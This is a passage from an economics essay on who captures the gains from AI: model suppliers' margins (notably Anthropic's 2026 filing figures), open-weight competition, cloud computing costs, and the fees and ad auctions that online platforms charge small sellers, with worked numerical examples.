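The personal computer shows how an entrant can win. IBM launched its PC in 1981, using ordinary components and an operating system, MS-DOS, from Microsoft, then a small company. Teece wrote that the IBM contract gave Microsoft instant credibility, but he counted IBM, which had shipped more than 500,000 PCs by the end of 1984, as the winner. Other manufacturers learned to build compatible machines, however, and Microsoft was free to sell MS-DOS to them as well. The hardware became a generic asset, and IBM sold its PC business in 2005. Software companies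 wrote their programs for the operating system, which made it the bottleneck.

Microsoft's contract with IBM gave it access to IBM's customers and the benefit of IBM's reputation, so it did not have to build a matching sales force. Microsoft also owned the part that every other firm came to need. Few entrants get such terms, because an incumbent that understands which asset will be scarce will try to keep it. Building complementary assets instead is slow and expensive. *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation* describes Tesla, which had a relatively weak patent position, racing to acquire them in a capital-intensive industry.

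### "Old Moats for New Models"

The same theory can be applied to the companies that build AI models. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted that a few large firms would dominate that market. "Moat" is business slang for anything that keeps competitors out.

Secrecy and patents were not expected to keep rivals out for long. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. In March 2023 somebody leaked the internal settings of Meta's Llama model, and by the end of that year about 30% of new language models from startups and universities were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

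They argued that the lasting advantage would come from six complementary assets:

- the computing systems used to train models
- the capacity to run models for millions of users
- safety and governance procedures
- tests that measure how good a model is
- large stores of non-public training data
- feedback from users, which may improve the model and so attract more users

Large technology companies already had most of these assets or could pay for them. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expected newcomers to end up mainly in the "application layer", building products on other companies' models, much as app developers build on Apple's and Google's phone operating systems. In MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay adds that the model owners would decide which applications to allow and what share of revenue their developers keep. CSET's *Promoting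 AI Innovation Through Competition* likewise predicted that control of computing, data, models and distribution would make the industry less competitive over time.

The prediction of a concentrated market has held up fairly well. Among the AI users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March 2026, 81% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini, 19% Claude and 16% Grok. The many small companies that sell AI-based products, including most AI-native startups, also fit the pattern of newcomers building on other firms' models.

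It is less clear that the old incumbents have won. OpenAI had no search engine, phone system or office software through which to reach customers, while Google had all three or close equivalents. OpenAI got much of its computing power through a partnership with Microsoft, somewhat as Microsoft had once used IBM to reach customers. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that newcomers might come to lead the industry if the decisive assets were not yet visible, though it would still be an oligopoly.

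They also thought that the best hope for open models, which anyone may download and adapt, was a "rogue" giant such as Meta that gave its models away to weaken its rivals, but they doubted that even this would end the leaders' dominance, because a downloaded model does not come with data centres or customers. Figures from the software organisation Mozilla, in Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*, are consistent with that doubt. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. For the same amount of work, they bring in roughly a twelfth as much as closed models (0.04 ÷ 0.33, compared with 0.96 ÷ 0.67).

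Those figures are good news for a small firm that uses AI. The studio needs a cheap model, and whether the model's maker earns anything matters little to the firm. Even if open models don't displace the leading suppliers, they can limit what those suppliers charge for routine work. A concentrated market for models can therefore still bring large gains to the firms and people who use them, at least while several suppliers compete.

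### When better AI makes firms larger

Large firms may also gain an advantage that does not depend on owning scarce assets. People get harder to coordinate as their number grows, which limits the size of firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, examines what happens if AI agents do not have that problem.

Their model separates competence, meaning how well a worker or AI agent does a task, from coordination, meaning how well it works with others. In their numerical example, a firm's output per worker is its competence multiplied by a term that depends on its size. Dividing up the work makes a growing firm more productive at first, but after a while the cost of keeping everyone informed outweighs the benefit. The most productive size is

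m* = 1.75 ÷ (1 − y) − 1

where y is the average coordination score of the firm's workers, human or AI. Skilled specialists score 0.75, which gives a best size of six. A score of 0.90 raises it to between 16 and 17, and 0.99 to 174. Competence does not appear in the formula. Doubling it doubles output per worker but leaves the best size at six.

At scores above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. If the market is big enough, almost all production ends up in one giant firm run by AI. Firms that employ people can survive in a market too small to absorb that firm's output. At scores below 1, market growth leads to more firms of limited size.

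Current AI appears to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or did not check results properly. They also cite OpenAI's Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. AI-native startups are smaller than other startups, which is consistent with AI's competence having improved faster than its coordination.

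The researchers stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. Regulation or a shortage of computing power could stop a firm from growing without limit. The model also leaves out most of what Teece wrote about, since every firm in it can use the same technology and none has a customer list or licence that the others lack.

No active firm in this model makes excess profit, not even the giant one, because an outsider could then offer to replace it on better terms for everyone. The savings go to customers and to workers whose skills are still scarce. A real giant would keep more if customers found it hard to leave or if nobody could finance an equally large rival. Better coordination could therefore explain why firms get larger, but competition and complementary assets would still determine how much profit they keep.

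### Can AI copy the complementary assets?

The main objection to applying Teece's theory to AI is that AI can make some complementary assets cheap. Software, product manuals, marketing material and customer support once took years and a large staff to build. If an entrant can produce them in weeks, they no longer protect the incumbent. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that technical change can reduce the value of such assets, and note that cheaper ways of adapting existing models reduce the need for a huge computing system.

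Defenders of the theory can reply that scarcity then moves to whatever AI cannot copy. To test this reply, suppose that any payroll software supplier spends $30 a year to serve one employee, and that an entrant must also charge $50 a year per employee to recover the cost of writing its software. The entrant breaks even at $80. If switching suppliers costs the customer the equivalent of $20 a year per employee, the incumbent can charge up to $100 before anyone leaves, which is $70 more than its running cost.

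AI now cuts the entrant's development cost from $50 to $5. The incumbent can charge no more than $55, so its margin drops from $70 to $25. It keeps some margin because customers who switch still have to move their records, retrain staff and trust a new company to get their taxes right. But an AI agent might also do much of the work of moving records. If that lowered the switching cost from $20 to $5, the incumbent could charge only $40 and its margin would be $10. Customers would then pay $60 less than the original $100.

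The objection and the reply can both be right about the same product, because AI removes the protection that came from the cost of writing code but not the protection that comes from trust or legal approval. But the reply can't be tested if its defenders name the scarce asset only after they know who won. They would have to say beforehand which asset will protect a firm, then check whether the firm can maintain its prices and keep its customers once rivals can copy everything else.

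## How much AI model and cloud suppliers take

Nearly every firm in the examples so far rents its AI. The design studio pays its supplier $2 of the $30 it saves on each job. Whether the fee stays that low depends mainly on what other models the studio could use.

### What limits the price of a model

No supplier could charge the studio more than the $30 it saves. The limit is lower if there is a good alternative. Suppose the next-best model would save $29 a job and costs 50 cents, and that moving to it (rewriting instructions, checking the new output) would cost the equivalent of another 50 cents a job. The most the current supplier can charge before the studio leaves is:

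price of next-best model + difference in value + cost of switching = $0.50 + $1.00 + $0.50 = $2

If the supplier releases a model that saves $40 a job while its rival's model stays the same, the limit rises to $12. The studio still keeps $28, because that is what it would have after moving to the rival, so the supplier can take the whole improvement. If the rival's model then improves to save $39, the limit falls back to $2 and the studio keeps $38. Users therefore gain from AI progress mainly when the second-best model gets better.

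Real suppliers rarely take that much, because they charge many customers the same price. At $12 a job, a studio that gained less from the new model would leave, so the supplier may charge $6 instead, and the customers who gain most keep the difference.

In 2026, the value of the tools themselves limited some companies' gains. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes corporate "sticker shock" at AI bills. It cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" from their AI investments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

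### Open-weight models and the frontier premium

The developer of an open-weight model can't keep the price high, because any company with suitable computers can download the model and sell access to it. Competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. American hosts such as Fireworks run it on computers in the United States and sell access to it.

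Mozilla estimates that open models do a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money. By those figures, total spending would fall by 88% if closed models were priced the same. Not all of that premium is rent, since closed models may be used for harder jobs and may cost more to run. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in Tech Policy Press that the performance gap has narrowed sharply over the past year, which should shrink the premium.

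Suppliers can charge a steep premium for their best models. They price by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to Sacra, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, charges $10 per million tokens of output for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, which it sells for the most demanding work. A small firm that needs the best model available therefore pays five times as much per token as one that can use the cheapest for routine emails.

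Some price differences reflect suppliers' costs. Suppliers charge five or six times as much for text a model writes as for text it reads because the model can read a whole prompt in one pass but writes one token at a time (PitchBook, 2026). Each token requires another pass through the entire model in memory. A host with many customers can batch their requests so that one pass serves all of them. A price cut reduces the supplier's margin unless better hardware or fuller use of it has lowered costs.

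Closed suppliers also compete with one another on price. According to Sacra, OpenAI has aggressively cut the prices it charges developers. In one week of August 2026, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Opus may still have earned more, because the ranking measures tokens rather than revenue.

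### An 85% margin

Anthropic has published the most detailed financial accounts of any model supplier. It had to publish them before it could sell shares to the public, and they appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and in later amendments. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

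In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*. Its margin over serving cost was therefore:

(16.28 − 2.4) ÷ 16.28 ≈ 85%

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same 85% figure, which means customers were paying nearly seven times what it cost to run the models for them.

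The margin had risen very fast. Kahn reports that serving costs grew by 135% in a year, which implies they were about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so the margin was about 12%. The research organisation Epoch AI cites a press report that puts the margin for all of 2025 at 40%. Either Anthropic's models became much cheaper to run per dollar of sales, or customers became willing to pay more for what the models did. Either way, Anthropic did not pass most of the improvement on to customers through lower prices during those months, although customers did get better models.

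### Why the margin is not profit

Serving cost excludes the cost of developing the models. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research. That description seems wrong, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower total for all the company's computing in those six months, including serving. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research spending, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion serving cost was all computing, about $6.5 billion was spent on computing for research and other uses.

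On that reading, each dollar of revenue in the first half came with 15 cents of serving costs, 60 cents of research costs, and about 30 cents of sales, administration and other costs. Those costs total about $1.05, which means an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the loss at $693 million.

For the same six months, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, before share-based pay and some other non-cash charges. The official net loss was about $80 billion, nearly all of it from notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt to the noteholders, but no money left the company.

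Anthropic could not keep its 85% margin over serving cost if it stopped research. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in the third quarter. A supplier that stopped developing models would soon be selling outdated ones against cheaper copies. Research is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-off investment, and most of the margin pays for the next model.

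The quarterly figures show how unstable the remainder is. The first row follows by subtraction from the half-year and second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72 cents | −$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48 cents | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58 cents | −$0.6bn |

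Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Price cuts also contributed to the loss. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. The same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion at the old prices, so customers paid roughly 3.4% less for it. That is a substantial cut for three months, but it is small compared with the margin.

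### Where the computing money goes

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 57 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. Most of its computing comes from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites SpaceX's prospectus, which records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

Much of what customers pay cloud companies eventually reaches chip makers. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of the cost of a data centre. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they can keep more of the money.

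Short-term computing provides the clearest sign of rent. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of it at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. If those prices were 50% higher, about $1.7 billion of the $5 billion was a premium for immediate supply. Some of that premium would compensate the owners for the risk that their machines sit idle later, and the rest would be rent they earned by having computers available when others had run out.

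Anthropic has responded by promising to buy far more in advance. Rijo puts its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Sacra reports that half of the total falls due before 2031 and $69.8 billion within twelve months. Tully examined $630 billion of these contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. If demand for AI falls, Anthropic will still owe the cloud companies much of that money, and its owners will bear the loss.

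Some cloud suppliers also make money from AI model companies. Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns shares in it, offers Claude through its cloud and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, according to InterCapital, and will get part of that back as payment for cloud services. Lorica reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which may charge commissions.

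So far, companies that supply computing have received much more of customers' money than Anthropic has kept as profit. Its shareholders have gained mostly from the rising price of their shares, which depends on profits the company has yet to make.

### Who the customers are and how easily they can leave

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, though none accounted for more than 10%. They spent about $1.7 billion each on average. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, accounting for 74% of that year's revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent around $230 each on average. The largest customers can bargain over the price, but the smallest have to accept the list price or go elsewhere.

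Most of Anthropic's customers can switch suppliers quickly. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who paid by usage, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's sales in the previous three months. Anthropic had committed about 65 times as much to its own suppliers.

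Few customers seem to have used that freedom to leave altogether. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. Many of them had started small, so the figure reflects growth in spending more than loyalty.

Businesses can also move some of their work to another supplier without leaving the first. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, surveyed business leaders and found that companies used several model suppliers at once, probably because earlier software had locked them in. Farronato later joined an Anthropic advisory council, and the other three researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. But Sacra also describes companies moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model does a task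 best.

Krikorian expects switching suppliers to get harder. An AI agent relies on software around the model, often called a harness, which controls what the agent can open, remember and do. If a supplier owns the harness, a customer who leaves may lose years of stored instructions and context. If switching cost the studio $3 a job instead of 50 cents, the supplier could charge up to $4.50 instead of $2, even if the model were no better. Krikorian advises developers to store an agent's memory in a portable format and keep a second model ready.

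According to InterCapital, OpenAI gets most of its revenue from consumers, while Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and OpenAI has tested advertising in its free and cheaper versions. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who would leave if it charged them, as long as the adverts don't drive them away too.

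### Discounts for large buyers

Anthropic has tried to make its revenue more predictable by offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such a contract suits a bank that can commit to spending $10 million a year on AI, but it is too risky for a ten-person studio that might lose its main client.

For most small firms, the disadvantage is slight. A 20% discount on the studio's $2 fee would save a larger competitor 40 cents on a $110 job. The discount matters much more to a startup that sells an AI product, because model fees may be its largest cost. If those fees make up half its costs, a larger competitor that gets the 20% discount has total costs 10% lower.

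A small firm that pays by the month can move all its work when an open model catches up or a rival halves its prices, but a large buyer with a three-year minimum commitment can't. The large buyer's discount is worth most when prices stay steady, and model prices have been falling.

### When the supplier becomes a competitor

Model suppliers also sell finished products, including some that compete with their customers' products. Anthropic's Claude for Legal reviews contracts, as does Spellbook, which was buying Anthropic's models. Sacra cites a report in *Forbes* that Spellbook then moved much of its model spending to OpenAI.

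Suppose a contract-review company pays $10 per user each month for an AI model and $8 for everything else. At an 85% margin, the model's supplier spends $1.50 of that $10 on running the model, so if its other costs were also $8, it could sell a competing product for $9.50 and break even. If it charged $15, the contract-review company, whose costs are $18, would have to sell at a loss or close.

But the supplier was already earning $8.50 per user by selling the model, and at $15 it would earn only $5.50 from each user it took over. Entering at that price would raise its profit if it brought in many new users, or if the supplier could do the rest of the work for much less than $8.

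Competing with a customer also pays if the supplier was about to lose the $8.50 anyway. Cursor, which sells a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, based its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. Open models let small software companies rely less on their suppliers, which gives the suppliers more reason to compete directly for those companies' users.

Spellbook's response shows that rival suppliers offer some protection, but OpenAI sells its own products for professional work and could enter the same market. Asoni and colleagues note that companies may combine several stages of the AI business to work more efficiently or to control inputs that others need. Either motive could lower the price of contract review.

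### How a supplier can absorb a subsidy

When governments subsidize firms' adoption of new technology, a supplier with enough pricing power may end up with the subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a theoretical model with an established developer, a business that builds an application on the developer's AI model, and a new developer that arrives later.

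The application business has to adapt the AI model to its users' needs. In the first period, it costs cQ² ÷ (1 + η) to reach quality Q, where c is a constant and η measures how open the AI model is. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but it also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt later. If the business stays with the established developer in the second period, its cost is:

cQ² ÷ [(1 + kα)(1 + η₂)]

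Here α is how much people used the application in the first period, k is how much the business learned from that use, and η₂ is how open the developer's second model is. If kα is 1, experience halves the cost of staying, so the business will switch only for a much better offer.

The established developer sets its fee and openness according to how strong learning is. When learning is weak, it opens its AI model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is very strong, it can open the model and charge a low fee, because the business will stay. When learning is moderate, it restricts openness to hold back the newcomer. So a company that publishes open models may stop once they threaten its later sales.

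Xu and colleagues show that when an application business receives a subsidy, the developer may raise its fee or reduce openness until it has absorbed the whole subsidy. This can leave the business and its users worse off than before. For example, if a subsidy of $1 per use leads the developer to raise its fee from $2 to $5 per use, the business ends up $2 worse off per use.

These results show only what can happen, and they depend on the market starting with a single developer. With several good models available, a supplier that raised its fee would lose customers. Small firms should therefore keep more of the benefit from a voucher they can spend on any AI model, including an open one, than from a subsidy for one supplier's product.

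### Nordhaus's 3%

Nordhaus's estimate of the share that innovators keep concerns profit, so Anthropic's adjusted profit of $1.62 billion is a closer comparison than its 85% margin. For that profit to be 3% of the value created, Anthropic's models would have had to produce $54 billion of value in six months, or about $3.30 for every dollar customers paid. Nobody has measured whether they did. The comparison also covers only one company, while Nordhaus's estimate covers all innovators over decades, including years after imitators had caught up.

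Investors seem to expect AI innovators to keep more than 3% of the productivity gains, or expect the gains to be very large. Lorica reports that Anthropic, in its filing, values the yearly output of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion. If AI added 10% to that, the gain would be $4 trillion a year, and a 3% share would give all AI innovators a combined $120 billion. Before the share sale, Tully reported an expected valuation for Anthropic of up to $2 trillion. At 25 times yearly profit, that valuation would require a profit of $80 billion a year, two thirds of the $120 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026.

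## What online platforms take from small sellers who use AI

A small online shop can change AI suppliers fairly easily, but it can't take a marketplace's customers with it when it leaves. The marketplace is therefore better able than most model suppliers to take a share of what the shop gains from AI. Some marketplaces now supply the AI as well.

### Sales gains from a platform's own AI

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software sellers use to run their shops. In April 2024 the platform added tools that write listings and make product images and videos. In July it added tools that produce daily performance reports, compare a shop with its competitors, suggest products and suppliers, and help with promotions and customer service. Each seller got one month free and then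 paid RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

The researchers linked records of every firm's AI use to its monthly sales from October 2023 to July 2025. They matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared how the two groups' sales changed. Among firms with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6% and the number of orders by 47.0%. The average value of an order therefore grew by only about 3% (1.516 ÷ 1.470 ≈ 1.03).

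Matching can't fully account for when sellers choose to adopt AI. A seller about to launch a new range has good reason to sign up for AI, but might have grown without it. Barwick and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, as Aldasoro and colleagues did for European firms, and those estimates confirmed the results.

AI made routine work cheaper and gave sellers and shoppers better information, both of which help explain the growth. With cheaper routine work, adopters produced more product content and changed their listings more often while spending less staff time per order. Firms whose costs had been highest relative to sales gained most. Adopters also improved the information available to shoppers by describing their products more fully, and gains were largest where demand was hard to predict and shoppers had trouble finding a suitable product.

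In the researchers' theoretical model, either smaller or larger sellers could gain more. The tools fill bigger gaps for a seller with few skills and little data, but a well-managed firm may be better at choosing among the suggestions, as in the Kenyan trial. On this platform, the smallest firms gained the most in percentage terms, though those gains can still be small in money. A 60% rise adds RMB 6,000 to a shop with monthly sales of RMB 10,000, while a 20% rise adds RMB 60,000 to one with monthly sales of RMB 300,000.

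Because the estimates cover only firms below RMB 5 million, they don't show whether small sellers are catching up with big brands. Caijing magazine's *AI全面入局618* (2026), a report on China's June shopping festival, suggests that leading brands were using AI to pull further ahead while small sellers struggled to attract shoppers. The report relies largely on interviews, but its account and the estimates could both be true.

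Some of the 51.6% could also reflect sales that competitors lost. If adopters grew by 30% while the matched firms shrank by 14%, the gap would be about the same (1.30 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.51). Barwick and colleagues therefore looked at whole product categories. In the categories where information had been poorest, existing firms sold more, more new firms entered, and sellers launched more new products. They conclude that AI expanded markets and did not just move sales to adopters. Shoppers may still have spent less elsewhere, such as on a rival platform.

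The study measures sales and orders, not profit after the platform's charges. Nordqvist (2026) also makes this distinction in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*.

### Smaller effects in randomised trials

The seven trials by Fang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but less evidence about small sellers. The chatbot, which raised sales by 16.3%, and the tool that wrote product descriptions, which raised sales by 2.1%, covered only goods that the platform itself sold, so the platform received the extra revenue. A tool that interpreted shoppers' searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish covered independent sellers too, and raised sales by 2.9%.

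The chatbot's 16.3% gain is relative to an automatic message saying nobody was available. When Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with human agents, they found no significant difference in sales. A chatbot that passed difficult questions to a person did about 11.5% better than human agents alone, but that result is only marginally significant. The comparison with no service may be more relevant for a small exporter who can't afford staff to answer questions in twenty languages.

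The trial of product descriptions supports the idea that AI helps by supplying missing information. Among English-language listings, AI text raised sales by 6.5% for products described in fewer than 50 words and had no significant effect on the rest. Smaller and newer sellers often had larger estimated gains across the trials, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

The trials' effects are much smaller than 51.6%, partly because each trial tested one tool for between a day and two months. They also measured something different. In the search trial, a shopper who bought from one seller instead of another added nothing to total spending, but that sale would count as growth for the chosen seller in the study of small firms. Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan worked on both studies and were consultants to the platform during the trials.

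### How the platform can recover the gain

Suppose a small shop on the Chinese platform sold RMB 20,000 a month before it adopted AI. A 51.6% increase adds RMB 10,320 in sales. If goods and delivery cost 70% of that, RMB 3,096 is left. The subscription costs RMB 99, or about 3% of that remainder.

A platform can collect more commission without raising its rate when a seller's sales grow. At a rate of 5%, it would collect another RMB 516, a sixth of the RMB 3,096 gain. Because the platform charges commission on revenue, it takes a larger share of the gain from sellers with thin margins. If goods and delivery cost 90% of the extra sales, the same RMB 516 would be half of what was left.

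Platforms can take even more through paid placement, because sellers bid against one another and push up the price. Suppose two sellers offer similar kettles and make $10 on each before advertising. The seller in the top place on the results page sells 100 a week, while the other has a free place lower down and sells 20. The top place brings 80 extra sales, so each seller will bid up to $800 a week for it. The platform charges the winner the amount its rival bid. After paying $800, the winner has $200 left, the same as the loser.

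Both sellers then get an AI tool that adds $5 to their margin on each kettle. The top place is now worth 80 × $15 = $1,200, so they each bid that much, and each has $300 left. The tool has created $600 a week (120 kettles at $5 each), of which the platform gets $400, or two-thirds, and each seller gets $100.

If only one seller has the tool, its rival still bids no more than $800. The seller with the tool wins at that price and keeps the whole $500 it gained on 100 kettles.

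| Per week | Before AI | Both have the tool | Only one has the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the top place | $800 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Left for the winner | $200 | $300 | $700 |
| Left for the loser | $200 | $300 | $200 |

The platform could recover some of that $500 by setting a minimum bid. If the minimum were $1,000, the seller with the tool would still buy the top place but would have $500 left instead of $700. To choose a good minimum, the platform has to estimate the seller's margin, which is easier if the shop runs on the platform's own software.

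Chinese sellers are probably closer to the case where both have the tool. According to an industry report cited in Sina's *70%商家已用AI、素材成本降90%* (2026), more than 70% of merchants on Alibaba's Taobao sites use AI. One of them is Duojimi, a jewellery shop described in China.com's *淘天发布AI经营白皮书* (2026), a promotional article about a white paper from Alibaba's shopping division. Duojimi used to buy designs for RMB 1,000 to 5,000 each and launched just over 100 a year. With AI, it keeps about 1,000 products on sale.

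If every jeweller lists ten times as many products, shoppers still look at only a few, and the best places on the page become harder to get. This may be one reason American small businesses that regularly pay for AI also devote more of their card spending to digital marketing.

Sellers can compete by cutting prices instead. If both kettle sellers cut their price by $5, the top place is worth $800 again and shoppers get the whole gain. The platform influences how sellers compete. It passes more of the gain to shoppers if its ranking favours low prices, and keeps more if it sells the best places.

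A platform can also raise its share by changing the page layout. Suppose it gives adverts more space, so that the paid place brings 110 sales and the free one only 10. Sellers with the tool will then bid up to $1,500, leaving each with $150, less than the $200 they had before AI.

### The theory of platform rents

The new layout earns the platform an extra $300 a week without increasing kettle sales. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato argue that platforms become better at extracting this kind of income as they grow, because their algorithms control what gets users' attention. The platform gathers that attention on the free side of its marketplace and resells it to suppliers and other advertisers.

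O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* defines economic rent as income above a competitive market rate that someone collects through unequal ownership, information or power. It separates rents that benefit society, such as those that encourage innovation and new markets, from rents that mainly benefit the powerful. Income from an AI tool that expands a market could be the first kind, but the $300 from the new layout would not be.

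*Public value and platform governance*, a working paper from University College London, distinguishes "network monopoly rents" from "algorithmic rents". A platform may collect both. It can charge a high commission because sellers can't find as many customers elsewhere, and it can earn more by choosing which sellers those customers see.

Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, apply the theory to advertising on Amazon. Shoppers rely on the order of the results, so they may keep clicking adverts near the top even when the information there is worse. This lets Amazon make a product's visibility depend on payment.

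Paid placement can also help entrants. A new kettle maker with no reviews may rank low however good its kettle is, and an advert gives it a chance to be seen. The overall effect of paid placement therefore depends largely on whether the adverts are worse for shoppers than the results they displace, which outsiders can rarely check. O'Reilly and colleagues want regulators to make platforms disclose the measures they use to direct users' attention.

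### Measured take rates

The best-known figures on the share of sellers' revenue that platforms take are for Amazon. Based on accounts from a sample of sellers, Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue* reports that Amazon's share rose from 40% to more than 50% in five years. Fortune (2024) places the increase between 2017 and 2022. A typical seller paid a 15% transaction fee, 20% to 35% for storage and delivery, and up to 15% for advertising and promotions. The transaction fee had not changed in over a decade, so the increase came from the other charges.

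Only part of a take rate is rent. A seller that didn't use Amazon's warehouses would have to pay somebody else to store and deliver its goods. If those services cost 25% of revenue and Amazon takes 50%, the other 25% pays for access to customers and a visible place on the page, and some of that covers the cost of running the site.

Almost all of the increase also came before ChatGPT's release, so it does not show how much of the gain from AI Amazon takes. But Amazon was able to raise its share without driving sellers away. At the end of 2023, independent sellers accounted for more than 60% of the goods sold through Amazon for the first time.

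Nova's *Amazon seller fees 2026* gives a more recent and lower figure. Amazon's fees were a median of 31% of sales across the accounts Nova tracked from April to September 2026. This is weak evidence that Amazon's share of sales has fallen, because those sellers may differ from the earlier sample and the 31% may leave out advertising. If they spent another 15% of sales on adverts, the total would be 46%.

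Sacra's *AI Agents vs Amazon's Ad Toll* reports that in 2024 Amazon took in $156.1 billion from services to independent sellers and $56.2 billion from advertising. An analyst told Del Rey (2025) that higher seller fees "may well be material" to Amazon's record profits, but advertising and lower warehouse and transport costs had probably contributed more.

### The platform's side

A platform can argue that there would be no gain to divide without its investment. The Chinese platform developed the models and combined its market-wide data with each seller's own, which a five-person shop could not have done. A month's subscription costs about a tenth of what Duojimi paid for its cheapest designs. By 2025, the platform that Fang and colleagues studied was paying to run AI in more than 60 applications and handle over a billion requests a day.

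Platforms can also use AI to make advertising more effective. Caixin Global's *E-Commerce Giants Step Up AI Rollouts to Boost Sales* (2025) reports that AI-managed promotions on Alibaba's sites improved merchants' return on investment by more than 30% in a year, across over a million products. Sellers can then pay more for adverts and still be better off, at least until competitors get the same results and raise their bids.

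A platform that takes too much from sellers may lose them, along with the products that attract shoppers. Amazon promised not to add new types of fulfilment fee in 2026 and to give sellers at least 90 days' notice of any increase. It also provides tools that show how fee changes affect each product. The promises and tools help sellers plan, but they don't limit how much Amazon can charge.

Competition between platforms could limit how much they take from sellers. Chen (2026) reports in *网店开在不同平台，生意能不能交给同一个AI来管？* that technology companies are competing to supply a single AI that manages a merchant's shops on several platforms. Such a tool could make it easier for a seller to move stock and advertising to whichever platform left it the most profit. Amazon is expanding its own assistant so that sellers need to ask it fewer questions, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's Seller AI Graduates From Chatbot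 to Operating System* (2026). A seller that relies on Amazon's assistant to run its shop may find it harder to leave the platform.

### When an AI assistant does the shopping

An AI assistant can compare kettles for a shopper who never looks at the results page. Suppose half the buyers in the original auction, 60 a week, use an independent assistant that recommends the two kettles equally often. The top place then brings only 40 extra sales, so the sellers with the AI tool bid $600 for it instead of $1,200, and each has $600 a week left instead of $300.

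The assistant could then sell its recommendation. If it named only one kettle, there would be no free second place, and each seller would pay up to $900, the entire margin on those 60 sales. That would leave each seller with $150 from the shoppers who still used the results page, half of what it had before anyone used the assistant.

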